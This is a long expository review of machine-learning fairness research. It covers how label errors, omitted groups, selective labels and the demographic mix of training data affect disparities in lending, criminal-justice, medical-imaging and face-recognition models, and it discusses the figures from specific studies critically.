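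Wrong labels can do harm even when proxies are weak. In COMPAS, where a positive label means that the defendant did not reoffend, flipping every positive label of the Black defendants left the disparity almost unchanged. But the true positive rate fell from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. The support vector machine classified all defendants in both groups as future reoffenders, which made it useless even though its equal opportunity difference was zero, a perfect score.

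### Leaving a group out

Ceccon and colleagues combined the two kinds of damage and concluded that omitting a group from the training data entirely may be better than including it with 20% of its positive labels wrong.

In their comparison, omission has the advantage in six of the eight pairs, but in five of those the advantage is smaller than one standard deviation. In the crime data, for example, it is 11 points with a standard deviation of 17. An average over ten runs is about three times as precise as a single run, so advantages this small could still be real. Even so, the advantage is clear only for marital status, at 13 points, and borderline for the crime and skin data. About half of the 13 points also appears when the labels are correct, so wrong labels can't explain all of it.

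Two of the published differences have the wrong sign according to the study's own averages. For the X-rays, the disparity is 6 points when women are left out and 9 points when they are kept but 20% of their positive labels are flipped. Leaving women out therefore gives a disparity 3 points smaller, but the published difference shows it as 3 points larger. The COMPAS figures have the same problem.

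The choice of algorithm also matters. Random forests trained on Adult produced a disparity of 30 points when women were left out and 20 points when they were included with 20% of labels flipped, so in this case badly labelled records were clearly better than none. In the crime data, random forests gave the reverse result, with a disparity of 16 points when the group was absent and 42 points when it was present with flipped labels.

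The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that adding badly labelled records can make a disparity worse. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend that developers reserve scarce, well-labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing, where it can reveal a disparity, instead of using it for training.

### Simple models, small groups and trusted labels

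The main results for tabular data come from logistic regression, which fits one set of weights to everybody. It can't learn a separate rule for group B unless some feature stands in for the group, so little is lost when B's records are removed. Random forests can learn different rules for different kinds of people, and removal changed their results more. The disparity by sex on Adult rose from 10 to 30 points, while the disparity in the crime data fell from 33 to 16. The study's description of the effect of removal, "mostly unaffected", fits logistic regression better than it fits these forests.

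The effect of removing people from the disadvantaged group also depends on the group's original size. The group makes up 11% of Folktables, 14% of the skin photographs and 19% of the German loans, so a model trained on the full data already reflects mainly the majority. In these three datasets, removal didn't significantly change the equal opportunity difference with any of the algorithms tested. The clearest changes came where the group was large, such as in the X-rays, 46% of which show women. The experiment didn't test enlarging a small group to half of the data, so the results don't rule out a benefit from doing so.

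Some of the null results are also imprecise. The German test set has about 100 people, around 11 of whom are young and repaid their loans. Because results varied between runs, removal would have had to change the average disparity by about 10 points to count as significant.

Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets "unbiased" only in the sense that they are random samples of the original data. Any skew in whom the police arrest is therefore also in the COMPAS test labels. The experiments show the effect of adding label errors, but not how much of the original disparity comes from errors already present. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats this as a general problem of recorded outcomes that differ from what people care about. It cites work by Obermeyer and colleagues in which a poorly chosen label produced racial disparities in access to health resources.

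### The Data Bias Profile

Developers usually have no clean test set, so Ceccon and colleagues propose a Data Bias Profile, a set of three measures that can be computed from the existing data alone.

- Representation difference is the advantaged group's share minus the disadvantaged group's. For the lender it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
- Separation difference is meant to detect label bias. A trained model ranks everyone, and the measure averages two gaps. One is how much more often a positive from A outranks a negative from B than a positive from B outranks a negative from A. The other is how much better the model separates positives from negatives within A than within B.
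- Proxy strength is the score of the classifier that guesses the protected attribute.

Adding one kind of damage at a time generally changed the matching measure and left the other two fairly flat. The exception was COMPAS, where flipping labels hardly changed the separation difference.

The evidence that the profile forecasts discrimination is much weaker and rests on a comparison of two cases, Adult by marital status and Folktables. Adult had strong proxies and signs of label bias, and its models were far more unfair. Removing the feature most correlated with the protected attribute greatly reduced the disparity in Adult but hardly changed it in Folktables. However, the representation difference would have predicted more unfairness in Folktables. It is 0.78 for Folktables, whose models had small disparities, and −0.04 for Adult, where unmarried people are a slight majority. The profile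 also has no thresholds, and its creators present it as a proof of concept.

The separation difference can be high even when every label is correct. If group B really has lower incomes, a repayer from A will outrank a defaulter from B more often than a repayer from B outranks a defaulter from A. Ceccon and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to tell corrupted data from accurate data about groups that differ.

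The same problem arises in work on images. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, studied models that outline objects such as skin lesions. They trained a model on part of the data, applied it to the rest and counted the pixels where its confident predictions disagreed with the annotations. More disagreement in one group suggests worse labels for that group, and the direction of the disagreement suggests whether annotators drew the outlines too large or too small. A model's own systematic errors can produce the same pattern, so the researchers treat the counts as estimates. They also found that biased outlines made the groups easier to tell apart in the model's internal features, so label bias can strengthen the group signal that makes it harmful.

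### When past discrimination favours the group it hurt

Ceccon and colleagues deleted people at random, but a prejudiced loan officer doesn't refuse people at random. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, showed that this difference can reverse the expected result. In their model, the more a decision-maker discriminates against a group, the more favourable the resulting algorithm is to that group. They develop it mainly for police searches and extend it to hiring, lending and college admissions. Applied to the lender, it has four steps:

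1. A loan officer sees everything in an applicant's file and also something the file leaves out, such as how the applicant explained a missed payment. From both, the officer estimates the chance of repayment.
2. The officer lends to members of group A whose chance is at least *c*, but demands at least *c* + *τ* from group B. The extra *τ* measures the officer's prejudice.
3. The bank learns whether someone repays only if that person receives a loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.
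4. A data scientist trains a model on the borrowers alone, using the file and the group to predict repayment.

Suppose 100 applicants from each group have identical files. In each group, the officer correctly judges that 40 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 30 have a 50% chance. The officer requires at least a 60% chance from applicants in group A and 80% from those in group B. In group A, 70 people get loans and 81% of them repay. In group B, 40 people get loans and 90% of them repay. The files don't record what the officer noticed, so the model predicts 81% for all 100 applicants in A and 90% for all 100 in B. A bank that automatically approves anyone above 85% would lend to everyone in B and nobody in A.

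The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let *μ* be the true repayment rate of B's applicants with a given file, and let *u* be how far the officer's extra information moves one person's chance above or below *μ*. The officer lends if *u* ≥ *c* + *τ* − *μ*. The repayment rate in the training data is therefore

*μ* + the average of *u* among people with *u* ≥ *c* + *τ* − *μ*.

A larger *τ* raises the cut-off, so the average of *u* above it rises or stays the same. Group A's figure doesn't depend on *τ*.

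The theorem compares a more prejudiced officer with a less prejudiced one. It doesn't guarantee that B will do better than A, since the groups may differ in other ways. The model is also inaccurate. In the example, the true repayment rate is 72% in both groups, so the model overestimates both, B's by more.

In police searches, the sorting works in the other direction but has the same outcome. Officers prejudiced against Black pedestrians search more of them on weaker suspicion, so a smaller share of those searches finds contraband. A model trained on those searches assigns Black pedestrians a lower risk than a model trained on searches by unbiased officers would.

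Rambachan and Roth illustrated this with New York police records from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They treated the officer's stated reason for a stop as the information missing from the file, and simulated increasingly biased officers by discarding some searches. As the simulated bias grew, fewer Black pedestrians were in the half of the population with the highest predicted risk. The simulation builds in most of the theorem's assumptions, so it shows that the effect can appear in realistic data, but not how often real institutions produce it.

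The reversal depends on several conditions, and in many systems at least one of them fails:

- The model must predict the outcome, not the earlier human decision. A model trained to copy the loan officer inherits the officer's prejudice. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a British medical school that did this in the 1980s. Its program learned from past admissions decisions and reproduced a bias against women and people with an immigrant background.
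- The data must not record a missing outcome as a negative one. If a hospital counts untested patients as healthy, a group whose members doctors rarely test will look healthier than it is.
- The recorded outcomes must be correct for those who have them. Label bias of the kind that Ceccon and colleagues injected breaks this assumption.
- The decision-maker must use information that the model lacks. Without it, the higher bar doesn't select better borrowers among people with identical files.
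- The model must be able to identify the group, directly or through proxies. If it can't do so reliably, the effect may go either way.

In the flipping experiments, proxies let a model apply wrong labels to one group, but in the last condition they let it give credit to a group whose members had to meet a higher standard.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data. A very prejudiced officer might lend to only three people in group B, and a model can't learn a reliable repayment rate from three borrowers. Other kinds of discrimination, such as reliance on stereotypes, may work differently.

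Finding out which case applies is hard because nobody knows how the refused applicants would have done. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when decision-makers used unrecorded information, the data may determine only a range for a model's accuracy and fairness. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes earlier medical research which found that evaluating a model only on patients whom doctors chose to test can seriously misstate its performance on everyone else.

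### Balanced images that still revealed gender

Photographs contain far more potential proxies than loan files do, most of them unlabelled. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested whether balancing the labelled content was enough. They used COCO, a set of photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object, and imSitu, which labels activities such as cooking. They discarded images until men and women appeared about equally often with each label, then trained a standard image network to recognise the objects or activities.

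To measure the effect of balancing, they trained one classifier to guess a person's gender from the labels alone and another to guess it from the network's outputs. Random guessing is right 50% of the time. Balancing made the COCO labels nearly uninformative about gender, with accuracy falling from 68% to 53%. Accuracy from the network's outputs fell less, from 70% to 63%. For imSitu, accuracy from the outputs fell only from 77% to 75%.

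To measure bias amplification, Wang and colleagues subtracted the accuracy expected from labels with the same number of random errors. By this measure, balancing raised amplification from 9.9 to 10.4 points on COCO and from 20.5 to 21.6 on imSitu.

They suggested that unlabelled content was responsible. For example, a dataset might show equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children might appear more often with women and more often in cooking scenes. A network that uses children as a cue for cooking will then predict cooking more often for women, even though the labels are balanced.

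The experiment has two weaknesses. Balancing cut COCO's training set from 22,826 images to 6,156, which made the network much less accurate. The guessers also received yes-or-no labels in one case and the network's numerical scores in the other, and scores can carry more information about gender even if the final predictions don't. Part of the measured amplification may come from this difference.

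A visual cue that reveals gender does not necessarily lead a model to make more mistakes about women, as Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*. They found such cues almost everywhere. A classifier given only the average red, green and blue of a COCO photograph scored 58% at identifying the person's gender, on a scale where 50% is chance. One given the photograph with the person covered by a rectangle scored 71%. They concluded that removing every such cue is largely infeasible, partly because a model may need some of them to recognise objects.

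*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) later tested the explanation about unlabelled features directly. The researchers trained networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, after adding noise whose colour correlated strongly with the answer. On test images where colour was unrelated to the digit, accuracy for the worst-served combination of digit and colour was 38%. Balancing digits and colours in the training data raised it to 84%. When the researchers added a small green cross whose position also correlated with the answer, and balanced only the colours, worst-group accuracy was 56%. Balancing can therefore work well, but it can fail when the data contain another cue that it doesn't cover.

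Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, tried to balance the unlabelled content too. They used an image generator to replace the people in COCO photographs with synthetic women and men, leaving the surroundings unchanged, so that each scene appeared with both. They then measured how much more the network's predictions revealed gender than the true labels did. The excess was 13.4 points for a network trained on the original photographs and 12.2 when they balanced the labels by discarding images. Balancing the labels by repeating images of the rarer combinations reduced it to 9.7, so balancing helped somewhat when it didn't discard data. Training on the edited photographs reduced it to 7.5, with almost no loss of accuracy.

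## How error falls as a group's data grows

Wang and colleagues' network lost accuracy when they discarded images to balance the data. The size of a dataset matters as well as its mix, and Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula that separates the two. It predicts a model's error on one group:

error ≈ *σ*² × *k*^(−*p*) + *τ*² × *n*^(−*q*) + *δ*

Here *k* is the number of training examples from the group and *n* is the number from all groups together. Examples from any group reduce the term in *n*, but only the group's own examples reduce the term in *k*. The constants *σ* and *τ* set the size of these two terms, and the exponents *p* and *q* set how fast the terms shrink. The last term, *δ*, is the error that remains however much data the developer collects.

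If one repayment rule fits both of the lender's groups and the model treats everyone alike, *σ* is zero, and a record from group A helps group B as much as a record from B does. If the lender trains a separate model for each group, *τ* is zero, and records from A don't help B.

Most cases lie between these two. Rolf and colleagues derive the error for one of them, a linear model in which the features have the same weights for everyone but each group has its own constant. The expected squared error on a group is the noise in the outcome multiplied by 1 + 1/*k*, plus a term proportional to *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of features. All the records help estimate the weights, but only the group's own records help estimate its constant. A few dozen of those are enough to estimate the constant well.

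### Doubling group B's records

Suppose that for both groups *σ*² and *τ*² are 1, both exponents are 0.5 and the floor is 10%. With 200 records from B and 800 from A, the error on B is 1/√200 + 1/√1,000 + 0.10, or 20.2%. In the table, the number of records from B varies while the number from A stays at 800.

| Records from B | Error on A | Error on B | Error on B after doubling B's records | Improvement for B |
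|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 17.0% | 33.5% | 27.6% | 5.9 points |
| 200 | 16.7% | 20.2% | 17.9% | 2.3 points |
| 800 | 16.0% | 16.0% | 14.5% | 1.5 points |
| 3,200 | 15.1% | 13.3% | 12.4% | 0.9 points |

Adding 25 records lowers the error on B by 5.9 points at the top of the table, but adding 3,200 lowers it by 0.9 points at the bottom.

The gap between the groups closes at 800 records each only because they have the same error floor. If B's floor were 15% instead of 10%, B's error rate would be five points higher at every sample size, and a balanced dataset would still leave a five-point gap.

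When the total amount of data is fixed, the mix with the lowest average error across the population isn't necessarily an equal split either. If the constants are the same for both groups, that mix gives the smaller group more than its population share but less than half the data. For example, with an exponent of 0.5 and a population that is 20% B, the best share for B is about 28%. It would be higher if B's own-data term were larger than A's.

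Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets and found that the value of a group's own examples varied widely. In one dataset, the task was to sort photographs of animals and vehicles by whether the subject moves through the air or over land. The exponent for animal photographs was 0.47, so doubling their number cuts that term of the formula by 28%. For women in the Adult census data, the exponent was 0.018, so doubling the number of women cuts the term by about 1%. This fits the earlier finding that deleting 80% of the women from Adult hardly changed the disparity.

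The fitted constants are unstable, and Rolf and colleagues warn against reading them literally. They drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews and used each to recommend a mix of two genres for a new training set of 40,000 reviews. The recommended share of one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%. On average, the recommended mixes still gave a lower error on whichever genre had the higher error than equal shares or population shares did.

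The formula also assumes that extra examples never make a model worse, which isn't always true. In an archive of skin lesion images compiled from several studies, one study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Rolf and colleagues trained a model without that study's images and tested it on images from the other studies. The AUROC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

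### Bias, variance and noise

The formula extends earlier work on why errors differ between groups. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the error on each group into three parts:

- Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available features. Two loan applicants with identical files may differ in whether they repay.
- Bias, in this statistical sense, is the error that arises when the learner's typical model departs from the best rule, for example because it can only fit straight lines to a curved relationship.
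- Variance is the error that arises because a model trained on one sample differs from a model trained on another.

The disparity is then the size of

(difference in noise) + (difference in bias) + (difference in variance).

The differences can have opposite signs and cancel out, so a small disparity doesn't prove that all three are small.

Collecting more records of the same kind mainly reduces variance. The error floor consists of the noise plus whatever bias remains with unlimited data. Reducing that bias takes a more flexible model, and reducing the noise takes new features. For example, if many people in group B have irregular incomes, a yearly total may be a poor predictor of whether they can meet a monthly payment. Ten thousand more yearly totals wouldn't fix this, but monthly bank statements might. Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can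 have equal expected errors across the groups without extra information, unless it departs from the best rule.

They tested the idea on the Adult dataset with random forests. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates (the share of high earners the model missed) fell by 40%. By extrapolating the curves, they estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates. The model trained on the full training set already had a false positive gap of about 8 points (11% for men and 3% for women), so more records of the same kind would probably not narrow it.

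Adding features might help more than adding data. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% and 46%, a much smaller gap. Chen, Johansson and Sontag suggest that the available features explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories could help.

A group's share of the data was a poor guide to its error in another of their experiments, where a model predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the data, compared with 71% for white patients. In a third dataset, of book reviews, the model predicted ratings less accurately for books by women, and the curves suggested that more reviews of books by the under-represented gender could remove the gap.

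These estimates of how well models would do with unlimited data are rough. Noise, the error that no model could avoid, is especially hard to measure, and three methods gave very different answers for the Adult dataset. For men, one method put it between 10% and 19%, and another put it at no more than 4%, though all three gave higher upper limits for men than for women.

### Chest X-rays of men and women

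Researchers can test this directly with medical images by changing the mix of patients while keeping the total fixed. In the best-known experiment, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020, *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*) trained neural networks to recognise 14 chest conditions in the NIH X-rays, using training sets with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women. They gave men and women the same number of cases of each condition, repeated the experiment on 20 random splits and tested the networks on each sex separately.

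Networks trained on one sex did consistently worse on the other. Even when the rarer sex made up a quarter of the training images, the average AUROC for that sex was significantly lower than after training on a balanced set. The result held for three network designs and for CheXpert, a second public collection of chest X-rays.

However, Larrazabal and colleagues found no significant difference in performance on women between models trained on half women and models trained only on women, and the same was true for men. The single-sex training sets had twice as many images of the tested sex, but this brought no detectable gain. That would be expected on the flat part of the curve, although losing the other sex's images may also have offset some of the benefit.

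*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with one image per patient and training sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% female. The proportion of women affected performance, strongly for some diseases, but didn't fully explain the gaps between the sexes. In the NIH data, the networks recognised pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, better in men even when every training image came from a woman. In CheXpert, they recognised it better in women at all three proportions.

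Anatomy could explain why error levels off at a higher level for women. The review *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast shadows can hide parts of the lungs from human radiologists too. Weng and colleagues tested this explanation by cropping out the lower two-fifths of each image, but the gap remained. They also trained networks on one dataset and tested them on the other. The large pneumothorax gap appeared only on the NIH test images, whichever dataset the network was trained on.

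Something about the NIH collection therefore seems to raise the measured error for women. Weng and colleagues found signs of widespread label errors in it, and differences in image quality are another possible cause. An error floor can come from the records as well as from patients' bodies, so better labels might lower it even when adding data from more patients would not.

Comparisons within a single dataset can't separate these causes. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.853 for men and 0.798 for women in CheXpert data that were 66% male, and links the gap to that imbalance. The imbalance may well contribute, but the same gap could appear if women's X-rays were harder to classify or had worse labels.

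### Skin lesions in younger and older patients

Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues found in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) that the training mix mattered for sex but much less for age. From 35,884 images in a public archive, they used linear programming, an optimization method, to select as many malignant lesions as possible while fixing the proportions of each sex and age group. Half of the lesions in every set were malignant, so the base rate was the same.

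The sex experiment used seven training mixes, from all male to all female, and tested on equal numbers of men and women. The standard network did better on men when men made up 75% or more of the training data. It did about equally well on both sexes when women made up 50%, 75% or even 95% of the patients. It did better on women only when the training data contained no men, and that advantage was smaller than the men's advantage with all-male data. Balance indices would not capture this asymmetry because they don't depend on which group is small.

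The age experiment used five age brackets and three mixes of training data. Patients aged 50 or under made up 35% of the data in the younger mix, 20% in the balanced mix and 5% in the older mix. In all three mixes, AUROC was highest for this group and lowest for patients over 80. This was true even in the older mix, where the network was trained on only about 120 images of the youngest group and about 820 of the oldest.

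Raumanns and colleagues suggest that wrinkles and changes in pigment make lesions harder to recognise on older skin. On this account, the lowest error a model can reach differs between age groups, and adding older patients can't close the gap. The age mix still mattered, because models performed better on patients aged 71 to 80 after balanced training than after training on the younger mix, in which that group was half as common.

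The study ran each condition with five random seeds and did no significance tests, so small differences between mixes may be due to chance. The older mix also had 2,348 training images while the younger one had 4,740, which makes it hard to separate the effect of age mix from that of total size. Neither problem explains why the models performed best on the youngest patients throughout.

Models don't always perform best on younger patients. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025), performance on chest X-rays was 5% lower for the two youngest age groups, which were also the rarest in the data. The study didn't vary the age mix, so it's unclear whether their small share is the cause. A gap between the sexes can also remain when their shares are equal. In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, a network for detecting the disease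 from brain scans did markedly better on women, although Raumanns and colleagues describe its training data as balanced by sex.

### Balanced training on tissue slides

A much larger study compared training on hospitals' existing mix of patients with training on a balanced mix. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) used 1.3 million images of tissue slides from 257,322 patients in New York, covering 25 organs. The models predicted the patient's sex, age group or self-reported race from the slides. To balance the training data, the researchers resampled cases so that each group appeared equally often.

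| Predicted attribute | Mean AUROC, observed mix | Mean AUROC, balanced mix |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.828 | 0.822 |
| Age group | 0.733 | 0.726 |
| Self-reported race | 0.662 | 0.644 |

Balancing slightly reduced performance on average, and for race it did so in all 25 organs. This may be because resampling adds no new patients. It repeats cases from small groups and uses fewer from large ones, so *k* in the scaling formula stays the same for the small groups and the model sees less variety overall.

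The study provides little evidence about whether balancing makes diagnosis fairer, because none of its models diagnosed a disease. It does show that tissue slides can contain strong proxies for sex, which models predicted from stomach tissue with an AUROC of 0.970.

### When groups need different rules

These results conflict less if the value of a group's own data depends on whether the group needs its own decision rule. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested this on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. They trained a model on a random part of each dataset. They then retrained its last layer on fixed-size sets in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and repeated this nine times.

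Some groups gained nothing from a larger share of the training data. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether its retraining data contained only older patients or none. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its retraining data contained none from that source. Alloula and colleagues found that the groups that gained most were not consistently those that had been rare in the first round of training, those on which the model did badly, or those with a lopsided mix of outcomes.

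A better predictor was the distance between two groups' internal features, the numbers the model's last layer uses to make a decision. The researchers compared only cases with the same label, such as men and women who both had fluid around the lungs. They measured the distance as total variation, the largest difference between the two groups' probabilities of having features in the same region. It is 0 if the groups' features have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap.

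They also proved a limit on how much the mix can matter. If the distance is at most *ε* and only the last layer changes, then

change in accuracy on a group ≤ 2*ε* + change in overall accuracy.

With a distance of 0.01, changing the mix can alter a group's accuracy by at most 2 points more than it alters overall accuracy. At larger distances, the limit is too loose to be very useful. In a test with coloured digits, the distance between red and green images was a little under 0.1, so the limit allowed a change of more than 15 points, but accuracy hardly moved. The measured distance correlated with the gains across groups in all three real datasets, which is stronger evidence.

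The features in these models generally differed more by attributes of the image, such as the angle of an X-ray, than by sex, age or ethnicity. Image attributes also mattered more when Alloula and colleagues retrained two large radiology models. Balancing the data by angle or imaging procedure raised average group accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect.

This seems to contradict the results of Larrazabal and colleagues and of Ceccon and colleagues' experiment on the NIH data, where networks did worse on the sex missing from the training data. The difference is partly explained by the first round of training, which still included groups with a 0% share of the retraining data. When Alloula and colleagues trained whole networks, some of them from scratch, the effects were up to ten times larger, though they still tracked the distance between groups.

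A flexible network can learn a different rule for each group, according to a summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website. But training often favours the majority's rule because that lowers the total error most. Adding examples from the smaller group, or giving more weight to existing ones, can counter this. Rolf and colleagues found that extra weight helped most when a group was very rare, and that it helped less than a better mix of data would have.

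Collecting more examples may do little if the gap comes from how the model's scores are turned into decisions. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. A model can rank men and women equally well and still miss more disease in women if their scores are lower and the same threshold applies to everyone. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), which compares groups across 133 models for X-rays, skin images and retinal images, attributes the differences it finds to the use of a shared threshold.

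### Small shares of large datasets

A group's small share of the training data matters less when it still amounts to many patients. An earlier test of a commercial skin cancer network found no significant difference between the sexes, though the network had been trained on more than 150,000 images, mostly of men. Raumanns and colleagues contrast this with their own results. Their training sets for the sex experiment had about 3,500 images, so a 5% share was fewer than 180.

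The fairest mix also depends on how hard the task is for each group. Alloula and colleagues cite *Fairness of Deep Ensembles* (Claucich, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that equal shares don't always give the fairest model, because the task can be harder for one group. If group B has the higher floor, the lender may need more records from B than from A to make the model's errors on the two groups equal, and even more records from B won't be enough if B's floor is above the error the model already achieves on A.

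Measuring how a group's error changes with more training data requires test data, which small groups also lack. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) reports confidence intervals for a heart ultrasound model's balanced accuracy by race and ethnicity. The interval was 21 percentage points wide for white patients and 67 to 100 points wide for the other groups. With intervals that wide, a hospital couldn't tell whether doubling a group's training data had helped.

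## Whether balanced face datasets give equal accuracy

Face recognition is a good way to test the effect of balance because researchers have millions of labelled photographs and can change the mix of people while keeping the amount of data fixed. The usual task is face verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, and automatic border gates use it to check travellers against their passport photographs.

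To compare two photographs, a face recognition system uses a network to turn each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The system declares a match if the similarity between the two embeddings is above a threshold. A false match treats two people as one, and a false non-match treats two photographs of one person as showing different people. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

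Race became the main test case because the gaps were large and the mistakes could be serious. Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, cite NIST tests in which false match rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100. They also mention Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020 after a system matched his face with a suspect's. In the NIST tests, many algorithms from Chinese developers had lower false match rates on East Asian faces than other algorithms did, a sign that training data might matter.

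In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had already tested commercial programs on a related task, guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. An audit of finished products can measure this kind of disparity but can't identify its cause. The products could differ in training photographs, networks and settings all at once, and outsiders couldn't retrain them with just one of these changed.

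### Training and test sets balanced by race

*Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Deng, 2019) introduces two training sets, built at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications (BUPT) to study the effect of the racial mix. BUPT-Balancedface has 1.3 million photographs of 28,000 celebrities, with 7,000 people in each of four categories: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. BUPT-Globalface has 2 million photographs of 38,000 people, in roughly the racial proportions of the world's population. The matching test set, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), has about 3,000 people in each of the same four categories.

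Wang and Deng trained each network on faces from 12,000 people, raising the Caucasian share from 40% to 70% across networks and dividing the rest equally among the other groups. With a basic training method, this widened the accuracy gap between Caucasian and African faces from 5.5 to 7.7 percentage points.

A network trained on the balanced dataset BUPT-Balancedface was still more accurate for some racial groups than others. It was trained with ArcFace, a popular method that teaches a network to name the people in its training photographs while keeping a margin between each person's embeddings and everyone else's. Its accuracy was 96.2% for Caucasian faces, 94.7% for Indian, 94.0% for African and 93.7% for Asian.

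### Eighty-nine racial mixes

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, asked whether some unbalanced mix of races would be fairer than a balanced one. They drew 89 training sets from BUPT-Balancedface, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. One set was balanced, and the others ranged from slightly uneven to all one race. They trained two networks on each set, one with ArcFace and one with a standard method that has no margin.

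They defined bias as the variance of accuracy across the four races in RFW, which is the average squared distance of the four accuracies from their mean. For example, accuracies of 70%, 70%, 80% and 80% have a variance of 25. The table shows six of the mixes, with accuracies in per cent.

| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Variance, ArcFace | Variance, standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
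| 25% each | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| 30% African, others equal | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| 60% African, others equal | 76.0 | 72.1 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| All African | 78.9 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| All Caucasian | 66.5 | 73.1 | 84.2 | 76.9 | 40.9 | 30.8 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The accuracies are for ArcFace. Training on African faces alone gave less bias with both methods than balanced training did, and average accuracy rose slightly. With ArcFace, training on any other single race gave more bias than balanced training.

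The evidence for the 30% African mix, which Gwilliam and colleagues lead with, is weak. That mix produced less bias than the balanced mix with ArcFace and about the same with the standard method. With ArcFace, raising any of the four races to 30% reduced the variance, even Caucasian, the race the networks already recognised best. Of the 22 mixes closest to balance, 21 had a lower variance than the balanced one. A likely explanation is that the single balanced run was unusually uneven by chance, since the study reports repeat runs only for a separate experiment on single races. The evidence for the 60% African mix is stronger, because that mix reduced bias and raised average accuracy with both methods.

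Accuracy can also vary little between races because the model does badly on all of them. The training mix with the least bias under ArcFace, 25% African and 75% Asian, was less accurate than the balanced mix for all four races.

The separate experiment compared four training methods, training each network on all the BUPT-Balancedface photographs of one race and averaging five runs. Gwilliam and colleagues concluded that the data were "clearly the determining factor" in both accuracy and fairness. Their averages imply variances of about 3 to 15 for networks trained on African faces, depending on the method, and 28 to 46 for those trained on Caucasian faces. The method still made a difference, as accuracy on African faces ranged from 73.7% to 85.5% among networks trained on African faces. All four methods used the same type of network, so the experiment didn't compare architectures, though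 other researchers have searched for fairer ones.

Kolla and Savadamuthu seem to contradict the result for African faces. The standard deviation of accuracy across races was 4.7 points when they trained on African faces alone and 1.1 points when they trained on all four races. However, their four-race set was all of BUPT-Balancedface, about four times as large as the African set. Among the single-race training sets, the African set still gave the most even accuracy across races.

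### Mixes of men and women

Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, ran a similar test for gender. They trained 42 networks, using two datasets, three training methods and seven mixes of men and women. Five of the mixes matched each other in total people and total photographs. The next table shows results for these five on white people in MORPH, one of their test collections, using the most accurate combination of training dataset and method. The figures are the percentage of true matches accepted when the false match rate is 0.001%.

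| Women in the training data | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5 | 94.9 | 4.6 |
| 25% | 99.2 | 96.5 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 99.2 | 97.5 | 1.8 |
| 75% | 98.6 | 97.6 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 90.9 | 97.7 | −6.8 |

The gap was smallest when the training set was 75% female, and the same was true in the other three test groups. The study's abstract states that a mostly male training set minimises the gap, but its tables and conclusion contradict this. A later review, *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), also gives the figure as 75% female.

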